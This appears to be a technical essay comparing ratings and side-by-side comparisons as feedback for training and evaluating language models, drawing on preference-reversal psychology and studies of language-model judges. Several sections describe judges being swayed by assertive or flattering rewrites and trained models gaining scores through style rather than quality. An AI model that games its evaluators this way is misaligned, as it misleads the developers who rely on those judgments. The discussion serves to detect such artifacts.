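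In one experiment, 112 students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 KY programs. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students who saw both candidates offered an average of $33,200 to the one with more programs and $31,200 to the one with better grades. The order reversed among students who saw only one candidate, who offered an average of $26,800 to the one with more programs and $32,700 to the one with better grades. The $2,000 gap among students who saw both could be chance (p = 0.1), but the change in the gap when students saw only one was much too large to be chance.

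Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge in isolation. The students knew what a 4.9 meant at their own university, but were less sure whether 10 programs in an unfamiliar language was a lot. When Hsee asked how clear an idea they had, on a scale from 1 to 4, the average was 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programs. People who see one option rely on the attributes they can judge alone. A second option gives them a comparison for the harder attribute, so that attribute influences their judgment more.

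If this is correct, making the difficult attribute easier to judge should remove the reversal. Hsee tried this with two CD players and 202 students. One player held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. All the students learned that lower distortion meant better sound, but only half learned that most players fall between 0.002% and 0.012%. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, a review by Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), gives the average prices.

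| Information and presentation | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|
| No range, side by side | $228 | $204 |
| No range, one at a time | $212 | $256 |
| Range given, side by side | $222 | $186 |
| Range given, one at a time | $222 | $177 |

Adding one sentence about the range removed the reversal. In a companion experiment with televisions, Hsee made both attributes hard to judge by giving them as unexplained numbers, and there was no reversal. The reversal appeared once the students learned that one of the numbers was the warranty length in months.

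The same kind of information also changes how people use an ordinary rating scale. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a college applicant from 0 to 10 based on a score in an invented exam. Without further information, the students gave an applicant who scored 1,100 an average rating of 5.13 and one who scored 1,400 an average of 5.84. When the students knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the averages were 3.04 and 8.30.

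Some attributes of language model responses are also easier to judge than others. An annotator can see at once that an answer is fluent and neatly laid out, but completeness is harder. If an answer lists six side effects of a drug, an annotator who doesn't know the drug can't tell whether the list is nearly complete, but a second answer that lists eleven makes the gap obvious. So a model trained on ratings of individual answers could improve mainly in fluency and layout, and side-by-side comparisons are a good way to check whether it did. Comparisons help less with correctness. If two answers give different goal totals for the same footballer, an annotator can tell that at least one is wrong and may look it up, but can't tell from the answers which is right.

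Extra material can also lower an item's rating when people judge it alone. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces above a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones, although the larger set contained everything in the smaller one. The order reversed when people saw both sets. Similarly, annotators scoring answers separately might rate a long answer with one clumsy paragraph below a short, clean one, but prefer the long answer when they compare the two and see how much more it covers.

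Side-by-side judgments aren't necessarily closer to the truth. Most users see only one answer, so a difference that only shows up in a comparison may not matter to them. Hsee and colleagues point out that joint and separate presentation are ends of a continuum, because people who judge options in sequence remember the earlier ones. For example, an annotator who rates ten answers to the same prompt in a row is partly comparing them.

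Whether people consider options separately or together can matter more than how they respond. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* varied both in experiments where people either chose a gamble or set a minimum selling price. With both methods, people favored riskier gambles when they considered the gambles separately and safer ones when they considered them together. If this carries over to feedback, switching from a 1-to-7 scale to a 1-to-100 scale hardly changes the format when raters still see one response at a time, but showing them two responses at once changes it a good deal, even if the scale stays the same.

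### How a choice weights the most important attribute

The form of the response still has some effect of its own. In a matching task, people see two options with one value missing and fill it in to make the options equally attractive. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) found that people give the most prominent attribute more weight when choosing than when matching. Psychologists call this the prominence effect.

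In an invented example, one summary of a report has no errors and takes five minutes to read, while another has one small error and takes one minute. An annotator is asked how short the error-free summary would have to be to match the other, and answers "two minutes". The error-free summary takes five, so by that trade-off the one with the error is better. But if the annotator just has to pick one, the error-free summary is an easy choice because it is better on accuracy, the most important attribute.

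Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that people favored the option that was better on the most important attribute more when they chose between options or judged how strongly they preferred one than when they matched options or put a money value on each. Rating scales fell in between. According to *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences*, the responses differ because people give the most important attribute more weight when they are trying to tell options apart than when they are trying to make them equal.

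This mechanism differs from evaluability. Hsee notes that telling students the range of distortion eliminated the reversal, even though it did not change whether sound quality mattered more to them than capacity.

Graded comparisons ("slightly better", "much better") are a weak check for a developer who trained on plain comparisons, because they probably show the same prominence effect. Attribute scores combined with fixed weights are a stronger check because somebody has set the trade-off in advance, much as in matching. A model that has become slightly more accurate but much more long-winded might win the comparisons and lose on the weighted scores. That result would only show that the formats weigh the attributes differently, and the developer would still have to decide how much extra length a little accuracy is worth.

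### Language-model judges and attractive distractions

The argument for comparisons is fairly good when people are the judges, but when language models judge, comparisons have a weakness that scores seem to have much less. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured it by adding irrelevant features to answers. They had four open models from the Llama and Qwen families judge pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from several older models. After recording which answer each judge preferred, they had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to leave all facts, numbers and mistakes unchanged.

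The judges then switched their preference in about 35% of comparisons, but in only about 9% of cases when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. The gap appeared for every judge and every style, with the lowest rate for comparisons at 25.5% and the highest for scores at 12%. Larger judges did not consistently switch less often. In comparisons, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model switched more often than the 3-billion-parameter one, while the larger Qwen model switched less often than the smaller one. Tripathi and colleagues also made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on a leaderboard more assertive. Those models rose sharply in rankings based on comparisons and moved much less in rankings based on scores.

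Some of the switches might be reasonable, because making an open-ended answer clearer and more confident can improve it. For a cleaner test, Tripathi and colleagues wrote prompts with three formatting instructions each, such as a number of paragraphs or certain keywords, which a program could check. They told the judges to consider only those instructions, so when both responses followed all three, the right verdict was a tie. The judges gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but when comparing them declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, even though "tie" was an option.

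This supports the scores but also raises a doubt about them. A format that reports a tie nine times out of ten may look robust only because it misses small differences. Suppose a judge has a finely graded opinion of each response but reports it in whole points. A rewrite that raises the opinion by a tenth of a point will then change the score about 10% of the time, which is roughly how often the scores differed. In a comparison, the same tenth of a point could decide almost every case. If so, the judge is just as biased in both formats, and the scores would also miss a *real* improvement of a tenth of a point nine times out of ten.

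Another part of the experiment shows that coarseness is not the whole explanation. Tripathi and colleagues took responses that broke one, two or all three of the instructions, made them more assertive, and paired them with unedited responses that followed all three. Without the assertive tone, both formats usually identified the better response. With it, comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the response broke only one or two instructions, while scores stayed about as accurate as before. The scores therefore still reflected the broken instructions. If the judge had the same underlying opinion in both formats, the response with the higher score would also have won the comparison. The judge must have given the assertive tone more weight relative to the instructions when it saw the responses side by side. This is a joint-separate reversal like those in Hsee's experiments, except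 that here the irrelevant feature gained influence.

That result covers only one distraction and one kind of flaw, a missing keyword, which is very easy to judge in isolation. It doesn't show that ratings on a 1-to-7 scale would reflect a slightly weaker argument or a less helpful example.

### Differences that tied scores hide

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, makes the case for comparisons. In a best-of-$n$ selection task, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of pairs of responses to the same prompt were tied.

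Landesberg measured success by recovery, the share of the possible gain over random selection that the judge achieves:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{m_J - m_R}{m_P - m_R}$$

where $m_J$, $m_R$ and $m_P$ are the average reference scores of the responses selected by the judge, at random and with perfect knowledge. If four responses have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives them all the same mark, the selection is random, its expected score is about 0.74 and its recovery is zero. Across the 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%.

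The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but most of the variation was between prompts. Some prompts get worse responses from every model, so a judge can raise its correlation by detecting those prompts, even if it can't tell the responses to each one apart. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. A prompt shifts the scores of all its responses together, much as a generous rater shifts all their ratings in a survey, and comparing two responses to the same prompt removes that shift.

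Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly, with ties allowed. Ties fell from 59.8% under scoring to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. GPT-5 had given equal scores to 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. In direct comparison it nearly always picked a winner for these pairs, and its accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 50% for guessing, so it could detect many differences that its scores didn't show. Accuracy ranged from 66.3% for the smallest differences to 94.1% for the largest.

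Three details limit this result. The 7,000 pairs included 500 in which one response was deliberately bad, which raised the recovery figures. The reference scores were stored labels rather than verified answers, so a bias shared by the judge and the labels would count as success. Landesberg also ran a strict test that used four responses per prompt, compared every pair and accounted for token use. In that test, comparisons did worse than scores, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5. Comparing every pair among four responses takes six judgments, while scoring each response separately takes four.

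Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) had already found both sides of this in *The Comparative Trap*. They tested judges on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and on 319 pairs in which one response looks good but fails to follow the instruction. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with the human label.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, comparisons | Misleading pairs, scores | Misleading pairs, comparisons |
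|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

Every judge did better with comparisons on ordinary pairs and better with scores on misleading ones. Ties may explain some of the advantage of comparisons on ordinary pairs, because Jeong and colleagues used the raw scores there. On misleading pairs, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, which rarely produces a tie. Comparisons trailed scores on misleading pairs by 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and by 2 for GPT-4o. All of these models are obsolete, so the table is better evidence that the pattern exists than of its size in current judges.

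Jeong and colleagues also read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the bad response but still preferred it. So they had the judge write an assessment of each response separately before comparing the two. On misleading pairs, accuracy rose from 36.1% to 54.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only from 85.9% to 86.2% for GPT-4o.

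These experiments suggest that a comparison magnifies whatever difference remains between two responses. That difference is often one of quality, but it must be something else when the responses are equally good. Responses from a newly trained model may be closer to equal quality, because training reinforces anything that raises the score, including style. The earlier estimate of the retained gain assumed that the comparison artifact $\Delta A_{\text{comparison}}$ is small when comparisons are the second format. With a language-model judge and a model that has learned to sound assertive, it could be larger than the rating artifact. A developer should therefore be suspicious of a gain that is larger in comparisons than in ratings.

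### Matching the second format to the suspected error

If training used ratings of individual responses, side-by-side comparisons are usually the best second format. They remove the effect of some raters scoring more generously than others, and they can reveal that the model improved only on features that are easy to judge when a response is seen alone. If training used comparisons, individual ratings are the better check because they are less sensitive to assertive or flattering style.

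If a gain disappears when answers are scored separately, it may have been a style effect, or it may be real but too small for the scale to show. To tell which, the developer can mix in pairs that differ by a known small flaw, such as one broken instruction, and check whether the scores differ. Describing the range of the scale, or showing an example of a poor answer and an excellent one, should also help, as it did for the students who rated exam scores.

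The two formats should also be used separately, because judging items in one format can affect later judgments in the other. Moors and colleagues cite a 1975 study in which people who had just ranked a list of items gave those items lower ratings, and a later study in which people who ranked first distinguished more sharply between the items when rating them. Human annotators should wait weeks before using the second format, or it should go to other annotators with comparable training. For a language model, a new conversation is enough to remove the first judgment from the context, but the model's biases remain.

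Changing the format and the evaluators at the same time makes a failure impossible to interpret. These invented gains, all on a common scale, illustrate the problem.

| Who judges, and how | If the evaluators were biased | If ratings had an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluators, ratings | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Original evaluators, comparisons | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| New evaluators, ratings | 0.12 | 0.28 |
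| New evaluators, comparisons | 0.11 | 0.11 |

A developer who collects only the first and last rows sees a fall from 0.30 to 0.11 in both cases and can't tell what caused it. Either of the middle rows would show the cause. People who know the subject are a better choice for the new evaluators than a second language model from the same family.

Comparisons should normally allow ties, since otherwise two equally good responses always produce a winner. Allowing ties is not enough for language-model judges, which rarely declared them in experiments by Tripathi and colleagues and by Landesberg. A developer can measure how often a judge picks a winner when there is no difference in quality by including pairs that are equal by construction, such as an answer and a more assertive rewrite with the same content. Forced choices are useful on these pairs because an unbiased evaluator should split them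 evenly. If the assertive version wins 70% of 200 such pairs, chance is an implausible explanation, because the standard error is only about 3.5 percentage points. On ordinary pairs, forcing a choice can reveal small differences that an evaluator would otherwise mark as ties, but it also produces some arbitrary answers.

Order effects are the easiest artifact to check for. People ranking job aspects favored those at the top of the list, and Tripathi and colleagues excluded GPT models from their experiments partly because those models so strongly favored one position. Showing each pair in both orders reveals this bias, and counting a win only when the same response wins both times keeps it out of the result.

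## Measuring agreement on individual responses

When a developer has judgments of the same responses in two formats, the measured agreement between the formats depends heavily on how one counts disagreements. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues had human ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs of responses, and they reported that the formats disagreed on about 60% of the pairs. Their table supports the view that the formats differ less than one would conclude from that figure alone.

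### Turning ratings into preferences

Ratings must be converted into preferences before they can be compared with choices. If response 1 got a 5 and response 2 got a 4, the ratings imply a preference for response 1. If both got a 5, they imply a tie. Converting the ratings for the 500 pairs gives the following percentages.

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 |
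|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Ratings favor response 1 | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Ratings favor response 2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The formats gave the same verdict for 40.6% of the pairs (13.3 + 13.1 + 14.2) and different verdicts for the other 59%. In most of the disagreements, one format had a tie and the other had a winner (45.0% of all pairs). The formats had opposite winners for only 14.2% of the pairs. Both had a winner for 41.5% of the pairs, and it was the same one in about 66% of those cases (27.3% of all pairs).

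A tie in one format and a winner in the other isn't much of a contradiction, since a seven-point scale can hide small differences. The comparison form also told annotators to use the "equal" option sparingly, which encourages them to pick a winner even when the difference is tiny. We would therefore expect more ties in the ratings (40.8%) than in the comparisons (30.9%). Rounding may also have added ties to the ratings. When Bansal and colleagues measured how well annotators agreed with each other, they averaged three people's ratings and rounded the result to a whole number. If they did the same here, averages of 5.67 and 6.33 would both round to 6 and count as a tie.

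People disagree about ties even when the format stays the same. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared the same 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one annotator called a tie and another picked a winner. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human annotators gave exactly the same verdict on 44.0% of comparisons, but picked opposite winners on only 10%.

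Researchers differ in how they count cases where one judgment is a tie and the other picks a winner. Bansal and colleagues counted them as full disagreements in their main figure, but gave them half a point when comparing annotators with each other. *MindTailor* (2026) also reports agreement with all ties left out, which raised the agreement between two of its language-model judges from 66% to 82%. *Distill, Debate, Discover* counts only opposite winners as a contradiction. All of these methods are defensible, so a developer should choose one before seeing the results and publish the full three-by-three table, from which readers can calculate the others.

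Leaving out ties makes the formats look more consistent than they are on the full set, because the pairs that remain are mostly those with a clear difference.

### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Two formats that gave random verdicts would still agree sometimes, and they would agree more often if both gave many ties. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

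Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the verdicts in one format had nothing to do with those in the other. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. To find $p_e$, multiply the frequencies with which the two formats gave each verdict, and add the products. For the human table this is

$$p_e = 0.408 \times 0.309 + 0.291 \times 0.320 + 0.300 \times 0.371 = 0.330$$

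so $\kappa = (0.406 - 0.330)/(1 - 0.330)$, or about 0.11. With 500 pairs the standard error is roughly 0.03, so the agreement is better than chance, but not by much. The same calculation works for the other ways of counting ties.

| What counts as agreement | Observed | Expected by chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same verdict, including ties | 40.6% | 33.0% | 0.11 |
| The same, with half a point for a tie against a winner | 63.1% | 56.3% | 0.16 |
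| The same winner, leaving out all pairs with a tie | 65.8% | 50.0% | 0.32 |
| Anything except opposite winners | 85.8% | 79.6% | 0.30 |

The raw figures range from 41% to 86% for the same 500 pairs. The corrected figures are closer together, and none is high. The 60% headline overstates how much the formats conflict, but an 86% headline would have overstated their agreement even more.

Correcting for chance can also change which judge ranks as more consistent. Bansal and colleagues made the same table for about 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Its ratings and comparisons matched 42.0% of the time, slightly more often than people's did. But GPT-3.5-Turbo gave ties more often in both formats, so chance alone would produce a match rate of 38.3%. Its kappa is only 0.06, about half the human figure.

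### Comparing each format with itself

In this study, people making the same comparisons agreed with each other only 62.7% of the time. The ratings and the comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time, counted the same way, with half a point for a tie against a winner. Changing the format seems to have added almost no disagreement beyond what already existed between people, so the kappa of 0.11 is less alarming than it would be if people using the same format agreed closely.

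The close match between 62.7% and 63.1% is slightly misleading because the two figures involve different numbers of people. The first measures agreement between one person and a group of three, while the second measures agreement between three raters and three people making comparisons. Pooling judgments removes some noise, so two groups of three making the same comparisons would probably have agreed more than 62.7% of the time. The format may well have had some effect. Measuring that effect would require two groups of three in each format, and the 60% figure is not a substitute.

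The ratings were noisy too. One person's rating differed from the rounded average of three others by an average of 1.08 points. In the pairs where the formats gave opposite winners, the two responses were only 1.28 rating points apart on average, so replacing a few raters could easily have reversed the order.

The study also confounds formats with people, because thirteen workers gave all the ratings and thirteen others made all the comparisons. If the second group happened to care more about style, that would look like an effect of the format. Bansal and colleagues redrew the three annotators per item four times, and the standard deviation of the disagreement was only 1.6 percentage points, so an unlucky draw doesn't explain it, but every draw came from the same two groups. A better design would have the same people judge in both formats, weeks apart, and have some of them repeat a format,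 as in the Dutch survey about jobs.

Even within a single format, people do not always make the same choice when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, all of them comparisons in which they had originally preferred one response. They preferred the same response again 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small and these were questions of personal taste, but a developer who expected 90% agreement between formats on such material would be expecting more consistency than people show within one format.

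Bansal and colleagues also had annotators rate each response from 1 to 7 while seeing both side by side. The preferences implied by these ratings differed from those implied by the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, about as often as ratings and comparisons disagreed. Annotators used the same scale both times, so the disagreement can't come from the difference between giving a number and making a choice. Bansal and colleagues think annotators attend to different qualities when they see two responses together, which fits Hsee's experiments. But they didn't collect a second round of separate ratings, which might have disagreed with the first nearly as often, so the 58% could be mostly noise.

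### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

If both formats give each response a numerical score, such as an average rating and a Bradley-Terry reward, a developer can use a correlation instead of counting verdicts. Noise in either score lowers the correlation. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a correction in 1904:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{12}}{\sqrt{r_{11}\, r_{22}}}$$

where $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the formats and $r_{11}$ and $r_{22}$ are their reliabilities. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.45 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7. Then the corrected correlation is $0.45/\sqrt{0.42}$, or about 0.69. This estimates how closely the scores would agree if the developer could average away all the noise by collecting endless judgments in each format.

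The remaining gap between 0.69 and 1 comes from stable differences between the formats, the $A_{if}$ terms in the earlier equation. The correction does not remove shared evaluator bias, because that bias is also stable.

The formula also gives wrong results when the reliability estimates are wrong. If they are too low, the corrected correlation is too high and can even exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. For example, with reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, an observed correlation of 0.45 becomes 1.30. In one of the analyses in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), the corrected value exceeded 1 in 42% of random resamples of the data. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with short questionnaires, whose underestimated reliabilities inflated the corrected correlations. Very low reliability makes the correction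 nearly useless, because even a small error in the reliability estimate then changes the result a lot. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) estimated a reliability of 0.093 for average human scores of occupations, which limits their correlation with even a perfect measure to about $\sqrt{0.093} = 0.30$.

Reliability also depends on the responses as much as on the evaluator. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, which contain no errors. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. So if a developer measures reliabilities on a mixture of excellent and terrible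 responses, then uses them to correct a correlation among similar responses from one trained model, the reliabilities will be too high for those responses and the correction will be too small.

When the same annotators use both formats, the reliabilities should come from those annotators repeating each format. If the developer instead calculates reliability from the agreement between *different* annotators, the corrected correlation will be too high. Differences in personal taste lower these reliabilities, and they also raise the correlation between the formats because each person brings the same taste to both.

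Two measures can both be reliable and still barely correlate. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one language-model judge with two groups of people who had scored the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Both groups' average scores were reliable, so correcting for noise did not reveal that the groups were measuring different things.

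### Scores and comparisons from the same language model

Scores and comparisons still conflict when the evaluator is a language model, even though a developer can then repeat judgments cheaply and rule out differences between people. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of judgment for 10,800 pairs of responses from a variety of models. On a 5-point scale, scores conflicted with comparisons on 23.32% of the pairs when Llama-3.1-70B was the judge and on 27.95% when GPT-4o was. The paper also counts a pair as a conflict if one format gives a tie and the other picks a winner, so these figures are comparable to the 59% for people, though the pairs were different and probably easier.

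They blame much of the conflict on rounding. Suppose a judge thinks one response deserves a 4 with 60% probability and a 5 with 40%, and that another deserves a 4 with 60% probability and a 3 with 40%. The most likely score is 4 both times, so the result is a tie, although the judge clearly leans toward one response. *TrustJudge* uses the expected score instead:

$$0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 5 = 4.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 3 = 3.6$$

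The method also asks for scores out of 100 and converts them back to the original scale. Llama-3.1-70B's conflict rate fell to 17.08% with expected scores alone, 17.94% with the 100-point scale alone, and 14.89% with both. The full method lowered GPT-4o's conflict rate to 22.60%.

Rounding explains only about a third of the conflicts for one judge and about a fifth for the other. Accuracy also improved much less than consistency. Llama-3.1-70B's new scores were closer to the human-checked scores than ordinary 5-point scores were in 51.77% of cases, where 50% would mean no improvement.

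Conflicts become much more common when the responses are similar. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) made easy pairs from the answers of six models of very different ability, and hard pairs from six answers by a single model. They measured how often a judge's comparison stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped, and how often it matched the judge's scores.

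| Judge and pairs | Same verdict in both orders | Comparison matches scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat, easy | 85.7% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5-Chat, hard | 56.4% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, easy | 92.8% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard | 75.0% | 32.5% |

GPT-5-Chat's comparisons agreed with its scores much less often than with each other, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the gap was very large. Ties may account for much of this gap, because a match requires the preferred answer to have the higher score, and a judge may give two good answers the same score. People also had trouble with the hard pairs. When different people saw the same pair in opposite orders, they gave the same verdict on 85.5% of easy pairs and 66.8% of hard ones.

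The hard pairs are the ones that resemble best-of-$n$ selection, so that method depends on exactly the distinctions about which the formats agree least.

Some of the disagreement is random and goes away with repetition. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models the same 29 pairs of good responses, asking for 50 comparisons of each pair and 50 scores for each response. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict, and for one question the figure was 56%. Two single runs conflict more often than that. If there are only two possible verdicts and 14% go against the majority, two runs will disagree $2 \times 0.14 \times 0.86 = 24\%$ of the time. A developer who compares one score with one comparison should therefore expect a lot of disagreement unrelated to the format.

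The scores were also noisy, with reliabilities of 0.58 and 0.77. The two responses' scores differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet the judges usually picked a winner. Yagubyan sees this as a sign that comparisons exaggerate tiny differences, though a real difference of 0.2 points could also produce a fairly steady preference.

A single comparison matched the majority of all 50 runs in 86.6% of cases, and reaching 95% took a majority of 11 runs. For the less stable half of the questions, even 50 runs weren't enough to reach 95%. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it. The judges were two older models from one company, and the pairs were chosen to be close, so other judges may need more or fewer than 11 runs. A developer can still apply the method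 to other judges by repeating both formats until the averages settle, varying the order of the responses in the comparisons. Any disagreement between the averages then comes from the formats.

### Why close pairs dominate the disagreement

The Bradley-Terry model explains why disagreement concentrates on similar responses. If two responses differ in reward by 0.2, an evaluator should prefer the better one only 55% of the time. Two evaluators with identical opinions of quality but independent noise will agree on $0.55^2 + 0.45^2$, or about 50.5%, of such pairs. If the difference is 3, each evaluator should prefer the better response 95% of the time, and they will agree on 91% of pairs. The average agreement rate therefore depends partly on which pairs are included.

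In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) argue that disagreements on close pairs do little harm if the goal is a ranking. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by exactly the difference in reward, so a reversal on a close pair hardly moves the ranking, while one on a distant pair is strong evidence of an error. They simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The rankings became much less accurate as the errors shifted to distant pairs.

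They found the same pattern with six language models judging school texts and student essays. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs of school texts, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet its ranking of the texts correlated at 0.68 with the human ranking, almost the same as GPT-5.4-nano's 0.69. Across the twelve combinations of judge and dataset, the accuracy of the ranking correlated at 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs, but at only 0.25 with consistency on close pairs. Twelve combinations is a small sample, and results from school writing may not apply to chatbot answers.

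This makes the results in the human table look better. The average gap in ratings was 1.58 points where both formats picked the same winner and 1.28 where they picked opposite ones, so the formats tended to disagree on closer responses. The difference isn't large, however, and all these pairs came from one model, Alpaca, so few can have been very far apart in quality.

A developer should report agreement separately for pairs of responses that are close in quality and pairs that are far apart. The gap in quality has to be measured with judgments that aren't part of the comparison, such as ratings by another group of annotators. Otherwise, one careless rating can both put a pair in the "distant" group and make the formats disagree about it. Frequent reversals on pairs that really are far apart suggest that the formats reward different things.

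### Agreement about which model is better

Developers who want to know whether training worked usually care about averages over many prompts. Two feedback formats can agree on these averages but not on individual verdicts, or vice versa. Suppose an old and a new model each answer 1,000 prompts, and each format yields a winner for every prompt. The table shows two invented outcomes.

| | Random disagreement | One-sided disagreement |
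|---|---|---|
| Both formats prefer the new model | 360 | 450 |
| Only ratings prefer the new model | 240 | 120 |
| Only comparisons prefer the new model | 240 | 0 |
| Both formats prefer the old model | 160 | 430 |
| Agreement on individual prompts | 52% | 88% |
| Kappa | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| New model's win rate in ratings | 60% | 57% |
| New model's win rate in comparisons | 60% | 45% |

In the left column, the new model has the same slight advantage on every prompt, and all other variation in the results is noise. The ratings on a prompt therefore don't help predict the comparison on that prompt, so kappa is zero. But the noise averages out over 1,000 prompts. The standard error of a win rate is about 1.6 percentage points, so both formats show beyond reasonable doubt that evaluators prefer the new model.

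In the right column, the formats agree on 88% of prompts but contradict each other about which model is better. All 120 disagreements go in the same direction, perhaps because the new model writes in a style that earns high ratings but loses comparisons. Collecting more data would not fix this. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) makes the same point about judges and people, finding that a judge can score high on standard agreement measures and still produce many false differences between systems. To check for this problem, one can label each pair by model, count the disagreements in each direction, and see whether the two counts are about equal.

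*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) gives real examples of both outcomes, though it changed the judge rather than the format. Five language models compared 4,000 pairs of responses from nine chatbots, and users had already voted on the same pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had kappas of only 0.27 and 0.30 with the users' votes, but each ranked only 2 of the 36 possible pairs of chatbots differently from the users. Claude Opus 5.5 had a kappa of 0.20 and differed on 6 pairs. GPT-6 Luna, run with reasoning turned off, had a kappa of 0.05 and differed on 15, close to the 18 expected from a random ranking.

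Some judges therefore ranked the chatbots well despite low agreement on single verdicts, but not all did. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of chatbots where users clearly preferred one. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced that preference for 22 of the pairs. Luna, the worst judge, failed to do so for 16, even with up to 100 verdicts. Some of the errors were systematic, so averaging more verdicts could not remove them. Opus 5.5, for instance, ranked the older Claude Opus 4 fourth, while users ranked it seventh.

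How often the formats agree on individual responses limits how well a reward model trained on one format can learn what the other rewards. The retained gain depends instead on agreement on averages. With only two models, this agreement can easily happen by chance, because two unrelated formats would favor the same model half the time. It is more convincing when the gain is similar in size in both formats, and when the formats also rank several other models of known quality in the same order.

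## Training on one format and testing on the others

Suppose a developer trains a model on comparisons and then tests it against a fixed rival. Its win rate is 8 points higher than before training when evaluators compare the answers, but only 4 points higher when they rate them. Half of the 8-point gain may be an artifact of comparisons, or ratings may be less sensitive and show only half of any model's improvement. A good experiment also includes a second model trained on ratings, because the two explanations predict different results for it.

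### The crossed experiment

The developer starts with one set of prompts and responses, and the same evaluators both rate and compare the responses. The developer then trains one copy of the starting model on the ratings and another on the comparisons. Both copies and the starting model, as a baseline, answer new prompts, and evaluators judge all of these answers in both formats. The results form a table with a row for each of the three models and a column for each format. Adding attribute scores as a third format would add another row and column.

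The columns need a common unit. A simple one is the win rate against a fixed reference model. In the comparison column, a model scores 1 on a prompt if evaluators prefer its answer to the reference answer, 0 if they prefer the reference answer, and 0.5 for a tie. In the rating column, it scores 1 if its answer is rated higher, 0 if it is rated lower, and 0.5 if the ratings are equal.

Treating the formats equally is difficult because five responses to a prompt give five ratings but ten pairs, so training on the same responses can mean training on twice as many comparisons as ratings. When Bansal and colleagues collected feedback from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the ratings cost $150 and the comparisons $600. But about 47% of the comparisons were ties, which their training method couldn't use. That left roughly 24,600 usable comparisons, almost exactly the number of ratings.

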